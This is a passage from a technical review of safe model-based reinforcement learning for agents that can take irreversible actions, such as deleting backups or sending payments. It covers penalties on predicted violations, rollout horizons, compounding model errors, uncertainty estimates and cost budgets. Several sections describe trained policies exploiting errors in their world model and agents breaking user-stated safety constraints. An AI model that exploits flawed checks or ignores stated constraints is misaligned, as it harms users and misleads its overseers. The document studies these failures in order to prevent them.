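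The sketch also has a problem. Thomas and colleagues remark that q cannot be greater than p, which is correct if the agent has some action whose lowest achievable risk is exactly p, since its risk within H steps cannot exceed its total risk. But then qγ^H can never exceed p, and the guarantee never applies. It can apply only if there is a gap, so that each action's risk is either below 1 per cent, say, or far above it.

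Such a gap may exist for a robot next to a ledge. It is less likely on a server, where much of the uncertainty comes from what the agent cannot see. Deleting an unfamiliar folder might carry a 0.1, 2 or 30 per cent chance of destroying the only copy of something, depending on the folder's name, age and contents. Reading the folder first could move many of these probabilities towards 0 or 100 per cent, which would help create the gap the theory requires.

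Massiani and colleagues reach a related conclusion for tasks where the permitted risk is zero. They also show that a fixed penalty is poorly suited to tasks that allow some risk, for which a designer would normally set a cost budget.

### The algorithm and its tests

Thomas and colleagues call their algorithm Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, or SMBPO. It adds the penalty to an existing algorithm called MBPO, and works as follows:

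1. A random policy collects some initial data from the environment.
2. The current policy runs for one episode, and the software stores every state, action and reward.
3. The software retrains a group of neural networks on all the stored data. Each network predicts the next state and reward, along with its uncertainty.
4. It recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far.
5. Starting from stored real states, the policy acts inside the world model for H steps. At each step, one of the networks, chosen at random, supplies the prediction.
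6. The software updates its estimates of how valuable each action is, using 10 per cent real data and 90 per cent predicted data. Any violation state has a fixed value of −C/(1 − γ), the total cost of the trap.
7. The software adjusts the policy towards actions with higher estimated values, and the cycle returns to step 2.

The rollouts can be short because they start from many different points along real episodes. If a robot was about to fall, a ten-step rollout from that point can show whether a different movement would have prevented the fall. Ideally the rollout length H is at least H*, but H* is unknown, and longer rollouts accumulate more prediction errors.

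The proof also does not cover the tested algorithm, SMBPO. For a learned world model, the guarantee requires the agent to judge each action by the worst next state that is possible under the model. SMBPO uses the average instead, because Thomas and colleagues found that it worked better. Using the worst case probably made the agent too cautious to explore.

The tests used four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Each earned reward for moving forward, with a small deduction for effort. An episode ended in a violation if the cheetah's head touched the ground or if any of the other robots fell over. Thomas and colleagues removed the bonus that the hopper, ant and humanoid normally receive for staying upright, so that the robots would not learn safety from the task reward.

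They set γ to 0.99 and H to 10, which worked slightly better than 5, and ran each algorithm with five random seeds. Four of the competing methods were model-free, meaning they had no world model and learned about danger from actual violations. Recovery RL hands control to a separate recovery policy when it predicts danger, and SQRL rejects actions that look too risky. The other two, Lagrangian relaxation and RCPO, trade reward against estimated risk during training.

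SMBPO matched or exceeded the rewards of the model-free methods with far fewer violations. Thomas and colleagues present these results only as curves of reward against total violations, so the exact improvement is hard to state. The comparison with ordinary MBPO better shows the effect of the penalty, because MBPO is the same algorithm with C set to 0. MBPO learned about as quickly but committed more violations, which suggests that a world model does little for safety unless training also penalises the violations it predicts.

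In another experiment, Thomas and colleagues set C by hand to several values. Larger values led to substantially fewer violations, but the robot took longer to learn to earn reward, a practical drawback that the theory doesn't account for.

None of these penalties eliminated violations during training. The first data come from a random policy, the world model predicts falls poorly until it has trained on some, and the policy continues to act in the environment while both improve. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, Zhang and Guo (2022) reran SMBPO on the same four robots, with three seeds and a million steps each. It again earned high rewards but still committed a small number of violations.

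Zhang and Guo's own method did about as well as SMBPO without a world model. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability that an action will lead to a violation, subtracts a multiple of that probability from the reward, and ends the episode early if the risk exceeds 0.9. The method was slightly worse than SMBPO on the ant and the cheetah and better on the hopper and the humanoid. For these robots, a good estimate of risk seems to matter more than whether it comes from a predicted rollout. But like a world model, the classifier needs examples of unsafe states, which are hard to collect safely on a server.

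The experiments support using the method to reduce violations, but some violations remain. Because a few destroyed databases are not acceptable in the way a few falls in a simulator are, an agent that trains this way still needs an environment where the remaining violations do no harm.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee needs a complete list of violations, because the penalty gives no protection against anything left out. For the robots, a simple test of whether the body had fallen was enough. For an agent with a shell and a payment tool, the designer needs tests that software can apply to a predicted state, such as "no restorable copy of the customer database exists" or "money has gone to a payee whom the user did not approve".

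Violations must also occur within H* steps of becoming unavoidable. For example, if the agent starts a deletion job that nobody can stop, the job has to finish within H* further steps. Because the limit is measured in steps, even a short delay can exceed it. A transfer scheduled for midnight may be only a few hours away, but an agent that runs a command every few seconds could take thousands of steps before then. A designer can avoid this problem by treating the start of the job, or the scheduling of the transfer, as the violation.

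The version of the theorem for learned models requires the world model to predict a set of possible next states that always includes the real one. For the PocketOS deletion, the set would have had to include the possibility that deleting one volume also removed its backups. For a payment tool, it would have to include the possibility that a request that timed out had still gone through, so that a second attempt would pay twice. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) obtains a stronger guarantee for robots with up to ten state variables, but it assumes that the designer already has exact equations for how the robot moves. Nobody has such equations for a live server and the banks and companies connected to it.

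A safe action must exist, and the agent must be able to recognise it as safe. In the theorem, this means that at least one action has a worst-case value of r_min/(1 − γ) or more. In unfamiliar states, such as when the agent has to run an unknown script, the set of possible results may be so wide that every action looks potentially disastrous, and the theorem then guarantees nothing. One remedy is to let the agent stop and report to the user, with a reward of 0. If no ordinary reward is below 0, stopping meets the condition wherever it is safe. Stopping may be unsafe halfway through moving a database, or after the agent has sent only one of two payments that must go together.

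Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, make such a fallback part of their method. They start with a cautious policy already known to be safe, and switch to it whenever the cost so far plus a pessimistic estimate of its future cost would exceed a set limit. Under their assumptions, this keeps expected cost within the limit throughout training with high probability, which SMBPO cannot guarantee. However, the method requires a cautious policy to be available from the start. A shell agent could fall back on read-only commands, but these would not stop a destructive job that was already running.

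Finally, the agent's policy must be optimal for the penalised problem, which no real training run ensures. Yun and colleagues raise this problem with methods that discourage violations without strictly ruling them out, arguing that the trained policy may do well in tests and still fail catastrophically in use. Lowering the value of one state in a neural network can also change the values of other states, which doesn't happen in a table of values, and *Safe Value Functions* leaves open whether any finite penalty is enough for networks. A penalty for deleting one backup might make a language-model agent avoid all deletions, or it might not stop the agent from deleting a backup with a different name.

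Randomness adds a further problem. SMBPO trains its policy with a bonus for choosing varied actions, to help it explore. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that with such a bonus, no finite penalty exactly reproduces the safe policy. A large enough penalty makes the policy's most likely action safe and unsafe actions as rare as the designer wishes, but their probability never reaches zero. Language-model agents usually choose their words at random too, according to the probabilities the model assigns. If an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of issuing a destructive command at each step, a company whose agents take a million steps a day should expect about ten such commands daily.

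## Short horizons and errors in the model

A penalty on predicted violations protects only against violations that occur within the few steps the world model looks ahead and that the model predicts correctly. A longer horizon covers more delayed harm but also lets more prediction errors build up. Thomas and colleagues found that ten steps were enough to reduce violations for simulated robots that could fall over, but some harm on a server occurs much later than that.

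### How errors build up

A world model produces a rollout by using each prediction as the input for the next one. If each step is correct with probability 0.99 and errors are independent, the probability that all ten steps of a rollout are correct is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If each step is correct with probability 0.95, it is about 0.60. Over 100 steps, these probabilities fall to about 0.37 and 0.006.

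Errors are rarely independent, though. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the exact result for two steps with accuracies p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ:

P(both correct) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If both steps are 95 per cent accurate and the correlation between them, ρ, is 0.5, the probability that both are correct is 0.93, rather than the 0.90 given by multiplying the accuracies. Such correlations were measured in the actions of agents, not in the predictions of world models. In ALFWorld, a text environment of household tasks, the correlation was positive for both models tested, so multiplying the accuracies underestimated how often a run was free of errors. If world models behave the same way, multiplying their accuracies also gives a somewhat low estimate.

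The product does not account for the drop in accuracy that often follows the first mistake. The model's next input is then a state that may not resemble anything in its training data. A model that wrongly predicts that a file survived a command will go on to predict that attempts to read it succeed. *G-Sim* (2025) attributes compounding errors in language models to their limited ability to track many things that change over time. Some errors are harmless, such as a wrong timestamp in a list of files, but an error about which files a command matches can hide a violation.

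### Short rollouts from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, worked out how far errors in a world model can mislead training. Let η be a policy's real return, η̂ the return that the model predicts, and ε the average gap between the real and predicted probabilities of what happens next. If the policy has not changed since it collected the data, their result for full-length rollouts becomes

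η ≥ η̂ − 2γr_max ε/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the real return may fall short of the prediction by up to 198 times the maximum reward for one step. No policy can earn more than 100 times that reward, so the guarantee has no practical use even when the error is only 1 per cent.

Their algorithm, MBPO, therefore uses short rollouts that start from stored real states, so errors from earlier in the task cannot carry over. SMBPO later adopted the same approach. At first, the theory did not support using even short rollouts, because the corresponding bound, taken literally, was best with rollouts of length zero, which means not using the model at all. Janner and colleagues then measured how quickly the model's error grew as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. The error grew more slowly when the model had more data, and a bound that uses the measured growth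 favours short rollouts if the error is low enough.

On the simulated one-legged hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but keeping them at 1 step preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but produced a worse policy, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) later introduced a method that adapts the rollouts to an estimate of where the model is reliable.

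A server agent could start its rollouts from snapshots of disposable machines or from logs. Logs are a weaker starting point because they may not record which files exist, so the world model would have to infer part of the state before predicting.

### Harm beyond the horizon

Digital harms differ in how long they take to occur, and also in how long people take to notice them:

| Action | When the harm occurs | When someone notices |
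|---|---|---|
| Deleting a folder and everything in it | At once | Often at once |
| Storing the wrong folder path in a variable | A few steps later, when a command deletes that folder | Soon after the deletion |
| Clearing system logs | At once | At the next audit, perhaps months later |
| Replacing a shared graphics driver | At once | When someone next runs a program that needs the old driver |
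| Leaving a password in a public file | When somebody finds and uses it | Possibly never |

A short horizon can be enough even when an agent makes a mistake long before it causes harm. For example, an agent may set a variable to the wrong path and later run a command that deletes the files there. The state is recoverable until that command runs, because the agent can still correct the path. A prediction made just before the deletion can therefore be early enough to prevent the loss, provided that the world model's input includes the variable's value, which the agent may have set fifty commands earlier.

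Looking even a few steps ahead can require remembering a great deal. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sets up a graphics program that needs one version of a driver, then plans to install a newer version for a different job. Only a predictor that connects the update with the earlier setup can foresee that the newer driver will break the program. Agents also need to remember rules. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents sometimes break a safety constraint that the user stated many turns earlier, even with no attacker involved. GPT-5.5 did so at a rate of 11.5 per cent.

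The example of cleared logs comes from *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a predictive guardrail for agents that operate computers. *SafePred* classes clearing logs as a long-term risk because nobody can trace past events at a future audit. But the loss is immediate, as with a deleted backup, so one step of prediction is enough if the designer defines the violation as the loss of the last copy. In another example, an agent changes a computer's main Python installation to get a project running, which breaks other software that relies on the old version. This damage also occurs early, and a check of the dependent programs would reveal it.

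Such definitions shorten the horizon, but the designer has to anticipate more, for example that audits need the logs and that other programs need the old driver. The world model also has to predict these hidden parts of the state, because the terminal may show only that the command succeeded.

Harm that occurs late is harder to handle. A designer can forbid leaving passwords in public files, but cannot list every action that an attacker could exploit. Chen and colleagues argue that attackers and changes in the environment can cause harm at any stage, so a rollout of limited length can't reliably cover it. Their world model instead uses the current state to predict both the next screen and, in words, the action's effect on the rest of the task, such as whether it creates an irreversible obstacle. This avoids feeding predictions back into the model, but it also skips the intermediate events,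 so there is no predicted sequence of steps to check against the real one.

Xiong and colleagues tested how much a guard model loses by relying on a predicted future instead of the true one. They trained the guard to summarise the likely future and then judge whether the agent's run is safe. On LPS-Bench, a set of long computer tasks, harm got through at a rate of 21.1 per cent with a guard trained without the summary, 7.5 per cent with the full system and 5.3 per cent when the guard received a summary of the true future. Errors in the predicted summary therefore removed only a small part of the benefit on these tasks.

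Even small risks that fall outside the prediction accumulate over long runs. If each step carries an undetected 0.1 per cent chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is 63 per cent. Shen and colleagues prove more generally that a violation eventually occurs with probability 1 if the minimum risks at successive steps add up to infinity, as they do for any constant risk above zero.

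### Estimating the cost that comes later

Safe reinforcement learning has a standard remedy for a short horizon, which is to learn an estimate of the cost that lies beyond it. If cₜ is the predicted cost at step t and V(s) is the estimated cost from state s onward, the total for an H-step rollout is

c₀ + γc₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹cᴴ₋₁ + γᴴV(sᴴ)

The estimate V, often called a cost critic, is learned from experience. When one state leads to another with a high cost, training raises the estimated cost of the first state, then of the states before it, and so on backwards. In principle, V can then reflect costs hundreds of steps ahead without a long rollout.

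*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) presents ITES, a method that combines a short rollout with such an estimate. One policy chooses a nearby subgoal, and a second policy moves the robot towards it. The world model is used to check the second policy's movements over the short distance to the subgoal. The cost critic covers the rest of the episode and steers the first policy away from subgoals that look safe but lead to danger later, such as a point behind an obstacle. A version without subgoals, which checked only ten imagined steps, was considerably less safe in a navigation task. Gorbov and colleagues could not lengthen its rollouts because the world model would diverge.

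In a C-shaped maze with episodes of up to 500 steps, a simulated ant trained with ITES reached its goal in 88 per cent of trials and spent an average of 15.2 steps too close to a wall, against a limit of 25. The most successful of six other methods reached the goal in 38 per cent of trials and averaged 83.6 steps too close to a wall. Three methods stayed within the limit but never reached the goal, mainly because the ant stood still. The reported spread for ITES was ±17.3 steps. If that is the standard deviation across the five training runs, at least one run must have exceeded the limit, because five values between 0 and 25 with an average of 15.2 cannot vary that much.

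A cost critic needs examples of delayed harm before it can learn to predict it. ITES also uses a classifier of dangerous states, which detected only 20 to 30 per cent of them after 30,000 random steps and needed about 500,000 steps to perform well. Such examples are easy to collect in a maze, but a company's server logs may contain no failed audit, or may contain one without linking it to the command that cleared the records months earlier. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes more generally that delayed harm is hard to attribute to an action, and that an agent can complete its task after taking unnecessary risks that its reward does not reflect.

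### Assuming the worst outcome

Another remedy is to make the agent cautious wherever the model is unsure. In theory, Thomas and colleagues do this with the predicted set of possible next states, T̂(s, a), that their theorem for learned models requires. They call the model calibrated if the set always contains the real next state, and training values each action by the worst state in it:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ min max Q(s′, a′)

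The minimum is over the states s′ in T̂(s, a), and the maximum is over the actions a′ available afterwards. Violation states are still traps with a reward of −C. Repeating the update leads to the same final values from any starting guess, because each round multiplies the difference between any two guesses by at most γ. If the model is calibrated, these pessimistic values never exceed the true ones, because T̂(s, a) includes the real outcome and its worst state cannot be better than that outcome.

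The theorem holds because, when C is large enough, every unsafe action has a true value below r_min/(1 − γ), and so its pessimistic value is also below that level. So if at least one action in the current state has a pessimistic value at or above that level, the action with the highest pessimistic value must be safe.

In the disk example, γ is 0.9 and the lowest reward is 0, so the required level is also 0. Suppose C is 0.12 and the agent finds an unfamiliar folder. The model predicts that deleting it could either leave a spare copy or destroy the only copy. Destroying the only copy is worth 1 − 9 × 0.12 = −0.08, so deletion falls below the required level. Listing the folder's contents leads either to a state where deletion is safe or to one where the agent can stop and report. The worst value of listing is 0, which meets the required level, so the agent lists the contents first.

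This example also depends on the list revealing what the agent needs to know. The update takes the maximum after the minimum, so it assumes that the agent learns, before acting again, which possible state has occurred. On a server, a command's output often doesn't show this.

Far from the training data, the predicted set may be so wide that no action reaches the required level, and the guarantee then no longer holds. Thomas and colleagues consider it plausible that some action reaches that level in states the agent has already visited, which is also where MBPO's short rollouts begin. Even in a familiar state, a command the agent has not tried may have a wide range of possible results.

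Calibration in this sense is hard to achieve even for robots. Thomas and colleagues suggest forming the set from the average predictions of an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. But a robot's position is continuous, so a handful of predicted points will almost never include the exact next state. SMBPO dropped the worst case, so its results do not show how well the pessimistic version works.

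### Raising the predicted cost

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose a less extreme form of caution. Their method, CAP, adds an amount to the predicted cost c that depends on the model's uncertainty u:

c′(s, a) = c(s, a) + κu(s, a)

The number κ sets the strength of the adjustment, and the agent must keep the expected total of c′ within a cost budget B. Ma and colleagues prove that the real cost exceeds the predicted cost by no more than an amount that depends on the model's error. A large enough u therefore keeps the real cost within the budget. For environments with a limited number of states |S| and actions |A|, they give a u that works with probability 1 − δ after n(s, a) tries of action a in state s:

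u(s, a) = √( |S| ln(4|S||A|/δ) / 8n(s, a) )

This formula is very cautious. With 64 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, the agent has to try each action in each state almost 8,000 times before u falls to 0.1. That would take about two million steps.

Ma and colleagues therefore use κ/√n(s, a) for small environments and an ensemble's uncertainty for larger ones. After each round of training, the software compares the policy's real cost J with the budget and corrects κ, using a step size α:

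κ ← max(0, κ + α(J − B))

The next policy has to be more cautious if the real cost is over budget, and it can be bolder if the cost is under.

In 100 randomly generated grid worlds with 64 squares, none of the policies that CAP produced during training exceeded the budget, and the final policies were close to the best possible. Versions with κ fixed at 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 stayed within the budget on average but exceeded it in some worlds, and they earned less reward. The agent had the most violations with κ at 0.

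Ma and colleagues then compared CAP with methods that have no world model. In one task, a simulated cheetah had to keep its speed below a limit. In the other, a car had to follow a track without skidding, using only images as input.

| Method | Cheetah episodes with a violation | Car episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| CAP | 1.7 of 100 | 93.3 of 200 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 108 of 1,000 | 101.3 of 200 |
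| FOCOPS | 202.8 of 1,000 | 172 of 200 |
| PPO, with no constraint | 378 of 1,000 | 196 of 200 |

On the cheetah task, CAP earned about as much reward as the two other constrained methods with a tenth of the data. Those methods also had no violations in their first 100 episodes, but only because the cheetah had not yet learned to run. The car results show how much CAP depends on the quality of its world model. CAP skidded in almost half of its episodes, and still skidded occasionally at the end of training. PPO-Lagrangian kept its number of episodes with skids close to CAP's by hardly driving.

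CAP has two drawbacks for irreversible actions. First, κ rises only after real costs exceed the budget, so the adjustment requires the accidents that the world model is meant to make unnecessary. Those accidents would have to happen in disposable copies of the agent's environment. Second, the added cost is κ times u. If every network in the ensemble predicts that deleting a folder is harmless, u is close to zero and no realistic κ makes the deletion look dangerous.

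Lin, Wang and colleagues describe WMRL, a similar method for language models. A language model predicts the results of experiments, and those predictions serve as rewards. At every training step, the software rescales the predictions to fit some real results. The rescaling preserves their order, so it can correct a predictor that is too optimistic overall, but not one that rates a destructive command as safer than a harmless one.

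### How training exploits a wrong model

A world model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how the agent trained on it will behave, because training favours harmful actions that the model fails to recognise. Suppose there are 100 quick ways to free disk space, all of which destroy something, and the world model recognises 99 of them as destructive. Each earns a reward of 1, against 0.81 for the careful route. With a penalty of 0.5, the 99 recognised shortcuts return 0.5, but the missed one still returns 1. If the agent ever tries the missed shortcut in a predicted rollout, training will make it more and more likely, until the agent chooses it almost every time.

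Ha and Schmidhuber's agents, trained inside a learned model of a game, found they could make fireballs vanish by exploiting the model's errors. *WoVR* (2026) reports the same danger for robots that follow written instructions. A video-like world model can generate a plausible but physically wrong success, which rewards the policy for exploiting the error. *WoVR* proposes refining the world model on the policy's behaviour as the policy changes. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes "hallucination drift", in which an agent explores states that its simulator never trained on and the simulator's responses stop resembling any real environment. Restricting the simulator to a fixed output format, such as valid web-page code, makes rollouts more stable.

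Agents do not always exploit errors in the model. On the hopper, Janner and colleagues found that the model's predicted returns closely matched the real ones, and in their other tasks the model tended to underestimate returns. They credit the short rollouts, which give the agent less opportunity to exploit errors. The survey also describes an agent that did better at office tasks after training in a language model's simulation than after training in the real environment. But these results concern average reward, which would hardly change if the model failed to predict one deletion in thousands of tasks. A penalty on predicted violations would not discourage that deletion.

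A designer could look for errors in the world model by using a disposable copy of the environment to test actions that the policy has started to favour, especially those with high reward and no predicted risk. Testing random commands would be much less efficient, because most are neither useful nor dangerous.

### Uncertainty in a language-model predictor

CAP and SMBPO both rely on ensembles of small networks, whose predictions agree where the networks have seen enough data and tend to differ elsewhere. Training several large language models just to compare them is expensive, and a deployed model is normally a single set of weights. Lin, Lan and colleagues point out that an ensemble of one model has no disagreement to measure, so uncertainty from too little data can't be distinguished from ordinary randomness in the environment.

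One substitute is to sample several predictions from the same model. If a command destroys the only copy of a database in three of ten predictions, a cautious training method can penalise it. The ten samples also form a rough version of the set that the pessimistic theorem requires. However, an outcome that the model gives a 1 per cent probability will be missing from all ten samples about 90 per cent of the time. An outcome that it gives zero probability will never appear, since all the samples come from the same weights. LoRA ensembles, which add small sets of trained weights to a shared model, offer more variety for a moderate amount of extra computation, but they may still miss the same outcomes as the original model.

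The samples also have to include unlikely outcomes, because one of them may be the outcome that matters for the penalty. A world model in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reasons about several replies that a customer might give, then outputs one likely reply.

Token probabilities require less extra computation, because the model already calculates them while generating text. In *WorldLLM*, Levy, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) trained an agent to seek out events to which a language model had given a low probability, in order to find gaps in the model's knowledge. This method can score an event only after it has happened. Before then, a low probability may mean only that the same result can be worded in many ways. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) deals with this by adding up the probabilities of responses that have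 the same meaning and correcting the totals against a reference sample. For commands, similarity of meaning is not enough, because two predicted outputs can differ by a single file name and have very different consequences.

A third option is a separate risk head, a small classifier that estimates the probability of a violation from the language model's internal activity. Lin, Lan and colleagues cite evidence that such classifiers can detect when a question has no answer, which the model's output alone may not reveal, but note that researchers have rarely used them to predict whether an agent's action is correct. A risk head avoids the problem of wording but needs labelled examples of destructive actions, and a policy trained against it can learn to exploit its errors, as it can with a world model.

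Any of these signals should be calibrated if it is to set a penalty. For example, violations should follow 10 per cent of the commands to which it assigns a 10 per cent risk. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) observes that the favourable calibration results for language models concern their confidence on individual questions. Those results do not cover a hidden state that a model has to track over many steps.

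The evidence for longer tasks is less encouraging. Lin, Lan and colleagues tested four models on three tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. Averages over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared late. Even perfect calibration at each step would not be enough to determine a whole run's chance of success. In their example, two steps each succeed with probability 0.5, depending on the same coin toss. The run succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, but never if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. Multiplying the step probabilities gives 0.25 in both cases, even though each is correct.

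These experiments measured confidence in finishing a task, and a world model's estimate of a rare violation could be better or worse. That estimate also needs a stricter test than calibration. If 1 command in 1,000 is destructive, a predictor that assigns every command a risk of 0.1 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but it gives deleting a database the same risk as listing its tables.

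## Limiting expected cost instead of fixing a penalty

To choose a fixed penalty, a designer has to decide how much a violation matters compared with the task reward. It may be easier to decide how often violations can happen. A constrained Markov decision process sets this kind of limit by requiring the agent to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected cost within a budget. The training software then finds the size of the penalty. However, any budget above zero permits some irreversible actions.

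### How the penalty follows the budget

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a task in reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a budget. If J_R is a policy's expected return, J_C its expected total cost per task and B the cost budget, the problem is

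maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ B

The usual solution multiplies the excess cost by a number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and subtracts the result from the return:

J_R − λ(J_C − B)

The policy's updates try to increase this quantity. After each batch of rollouts, the software also updates λ, by the same rule that CAP uses to adjust its caution about model errors:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − B))

The penalty λ rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under, and the step size α sets how fast it changes.

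In the disk example, deleting the backup returns 1 and the careful route returns 0.81. Suppose the budget is one deletion per 100 tasks, so B is 0.01, and that λ is 0.1 and α is 0.5. In a batch of 100 attempts, the agent deletes the backup 21 times. The update is

λ = 0.1 + 0.5 × (0.21 − 0.01) = 0.2

Before the update, deleting the backup was worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. It is now worth 0.8, slightly less than the careful route, so training starts to favour the careful route. If the agent then stops deleting backups altogether, λ falls by 0.005 per batch. After three batches λ is 0.185, so deleting the backup is worth 0.815 and is the better choice again.

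Each deletion gains 0.19, so the best policy under this budget deletes the backup in exactly 1 per cent of tasks, the most the budget allows, and takes the careful route in the rest.

In theory the method finds this policy if the problem meets certain conditions. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) cites a Slater-type condition, which essentially requires that some policy has a cost strictly below the budget. In practice λ tends to overshoot and swing back, as in the example, and the agent violates the constraint whenever λ is too low. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) traced the swings to the ordinary update, which responds only to the excess cost accumulated so far. They damped the swings by adding one term for the current excess and another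 for how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces the swings further with a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them.

### SafeDreamer and its successors

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) combined a cost budget with a world model that learns from camera images. The world model compresses each image into a short code and predicts the next code, the reward and the cost. Two other networks estimate the reward and cost beyond the predicted steps.

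One version of SafeDreamer plans before every action:

1. It generates many candidate sequences of actions, some at random and some from a policy trained only for reward, and predicts the result of each.
2. It scales each sequence's predicted cost up to a full episode. One violation in 10 predicted steps becomes about 100 in an episode of 1,000 steps.
3. If too few sequences are within the budget, it ranks all of them by cost, lowest first. Otherwise it discards those over budget and ranks the rest by reward, or by reward minus λ times the long-term cost.
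4. It generates new candidates similar to the best ones and repeats the ranking several times.
5. It carries out the first action of a sequence drawn from the final candidates, then plans again.

Another version trains a policy on 15-step predicted rollouts, with a multiplier on the predicted cost. This policy can act without planning, so it is closer to the proposal for language-model agents.

Huang and colleagues tested both versions in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach a goal, press buttons or push a box without hitting obstacles. On five tasks with camera input, the trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier method with a world model and a multiplier, with 94.3 per cent less cost. The planning version did better among moving obstacles. The trained policy was better at pushing the box, which required a precise manoeuvre that the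 planning version rarely found.

One competing method planned with the true simulator instead of a learned model, so its predictions were accurate, but it still struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its short planning horizon and its lack of any estimate of later costs.

SafeDreamer does not always behave usefully when it keeps costs low. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) compares it with the paper's own method, SPOWL, using position and distance readings instead of images. Each cell below gives the reward and then the cost per episode after 5 million steps. PPO-Lagrangian has a multiplier but no world model.

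| Task | SafeDreamer | SPOWL | PPO-Lagrangian, budget 25 | PPO-Lagrangian, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal, few obstacles | 12.0 / 10.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 14.5 / 19.7 | 8.5 / 13.5 |
| Point robot, goal, more obstacles | 5.2 / 0 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 2.0 / 33.7 | 1.8 / 35.9 |
| Point robot, buttons | 0.1 / 0.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 3.7 / 33.6 | 0.2 / 43.7 |
| Car, goal | 6.6 / 0 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 18.4 / 30.5 | 3.5 / 7.5 |

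On the button task, SafeDreamer avoided nearly all violations but accomplished almost nothing. SPOWL also trains a cautious policy with a multiplier, and it follows a plan instead of that policy only when the plan looks at least as good on both reward and cost. It replaces the planner's fixed cost limit with the average predicted cost of the policy's own rollouts, so the limit changes as the policy improves. Latyshev and colleagues found that a low fixed limit stopped the robot from exploring and a high one led to a steep rise in violations. SPOWL can still commit violations early in training.

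*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) builds on SafeDreamer to address another weakness of multipliers, which always leave some chance of a violation. It estimates which states have no expected future cost. In those states, it maximises reward only among actions that keep the expected cost at zero. In all other states, it ignores the task reward and chooses actions to reduce the cost. It first learns from recorded data and then continues training on the real system, including a robot arm. Because the method learns which states are safe, a state that it wrongly classifies as safe gets no protection.

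### SafeDojo: a robot policy trained on predicted video

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies a cost budget to a 7-billion-parameter vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. This model resembles a language-model agent more closely than SafeDreamer's small policies do. The world model generates video and has 14 billion parameters.

The policy proposes eight movements at a time, and the world model predicts the next eight video frames. One classifier scores each frame for task success. A second, much smaller network estimates the probability that each movement will touch an obstacle, based on the situation before the eight movements and the movements themselves. Giving this network the predicted future as well raised safe success in one test from 48 to 50 per cent but lowered overall success from 60 to 58 per cent. The world model therefore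 contributes mainly by supplying situations for practice, and adds little to the estimate of danger.

A rollout's reward is its average success score over all steps, but its cost is the average contact probability over only the 16 riskiest steps. If a robot touches an obstacle for 16 steps out of 240, then even with perfect predictions the average contact probability would be about 0.07 over the whole rollout, compared with 1 over the riskiest steps. A language-model agent needs something similar, because one destructive command among hundreds of harmless ones would barely affect an average over all steps.

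The software generates 16 rollouts from the same starting point and compares them using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It rescales the rewards and costs separately, subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. It then subtracts λ times the rescaled cost from the rescaled reward. The budget is 0.2, and the step size for λ is 0.05.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, explain why the order matters. If the software subtracts the cost before rescaling, the effective weight of the cost depends on how much rewards and costs vary within the group. Suppose that 50 of 100 attempts succeed and that one of those 50 deletes a backup. With λ at 1, subtracting first gives that attempt a score of 1 − 1 = 0, the same as an ordinary failure, and rescaling changes this to about −1. Rescaling the reward and cost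 separately gives the attempt 1 for the reward and 9.9 for the cost, so its final score is about −8.9 and the rare deletion has a large effect on the update.

Separate rescaling can also exaggerate trivial differences. If every attempt has a predicted risk between 1 and 2 per cent, rescaling makes that gap as wide as the gap between a safe attempt and a disastrous one. If no attempt in the group includes a deletion and the cost is either 0 or 1, neither method gives the policy any information about deletions.

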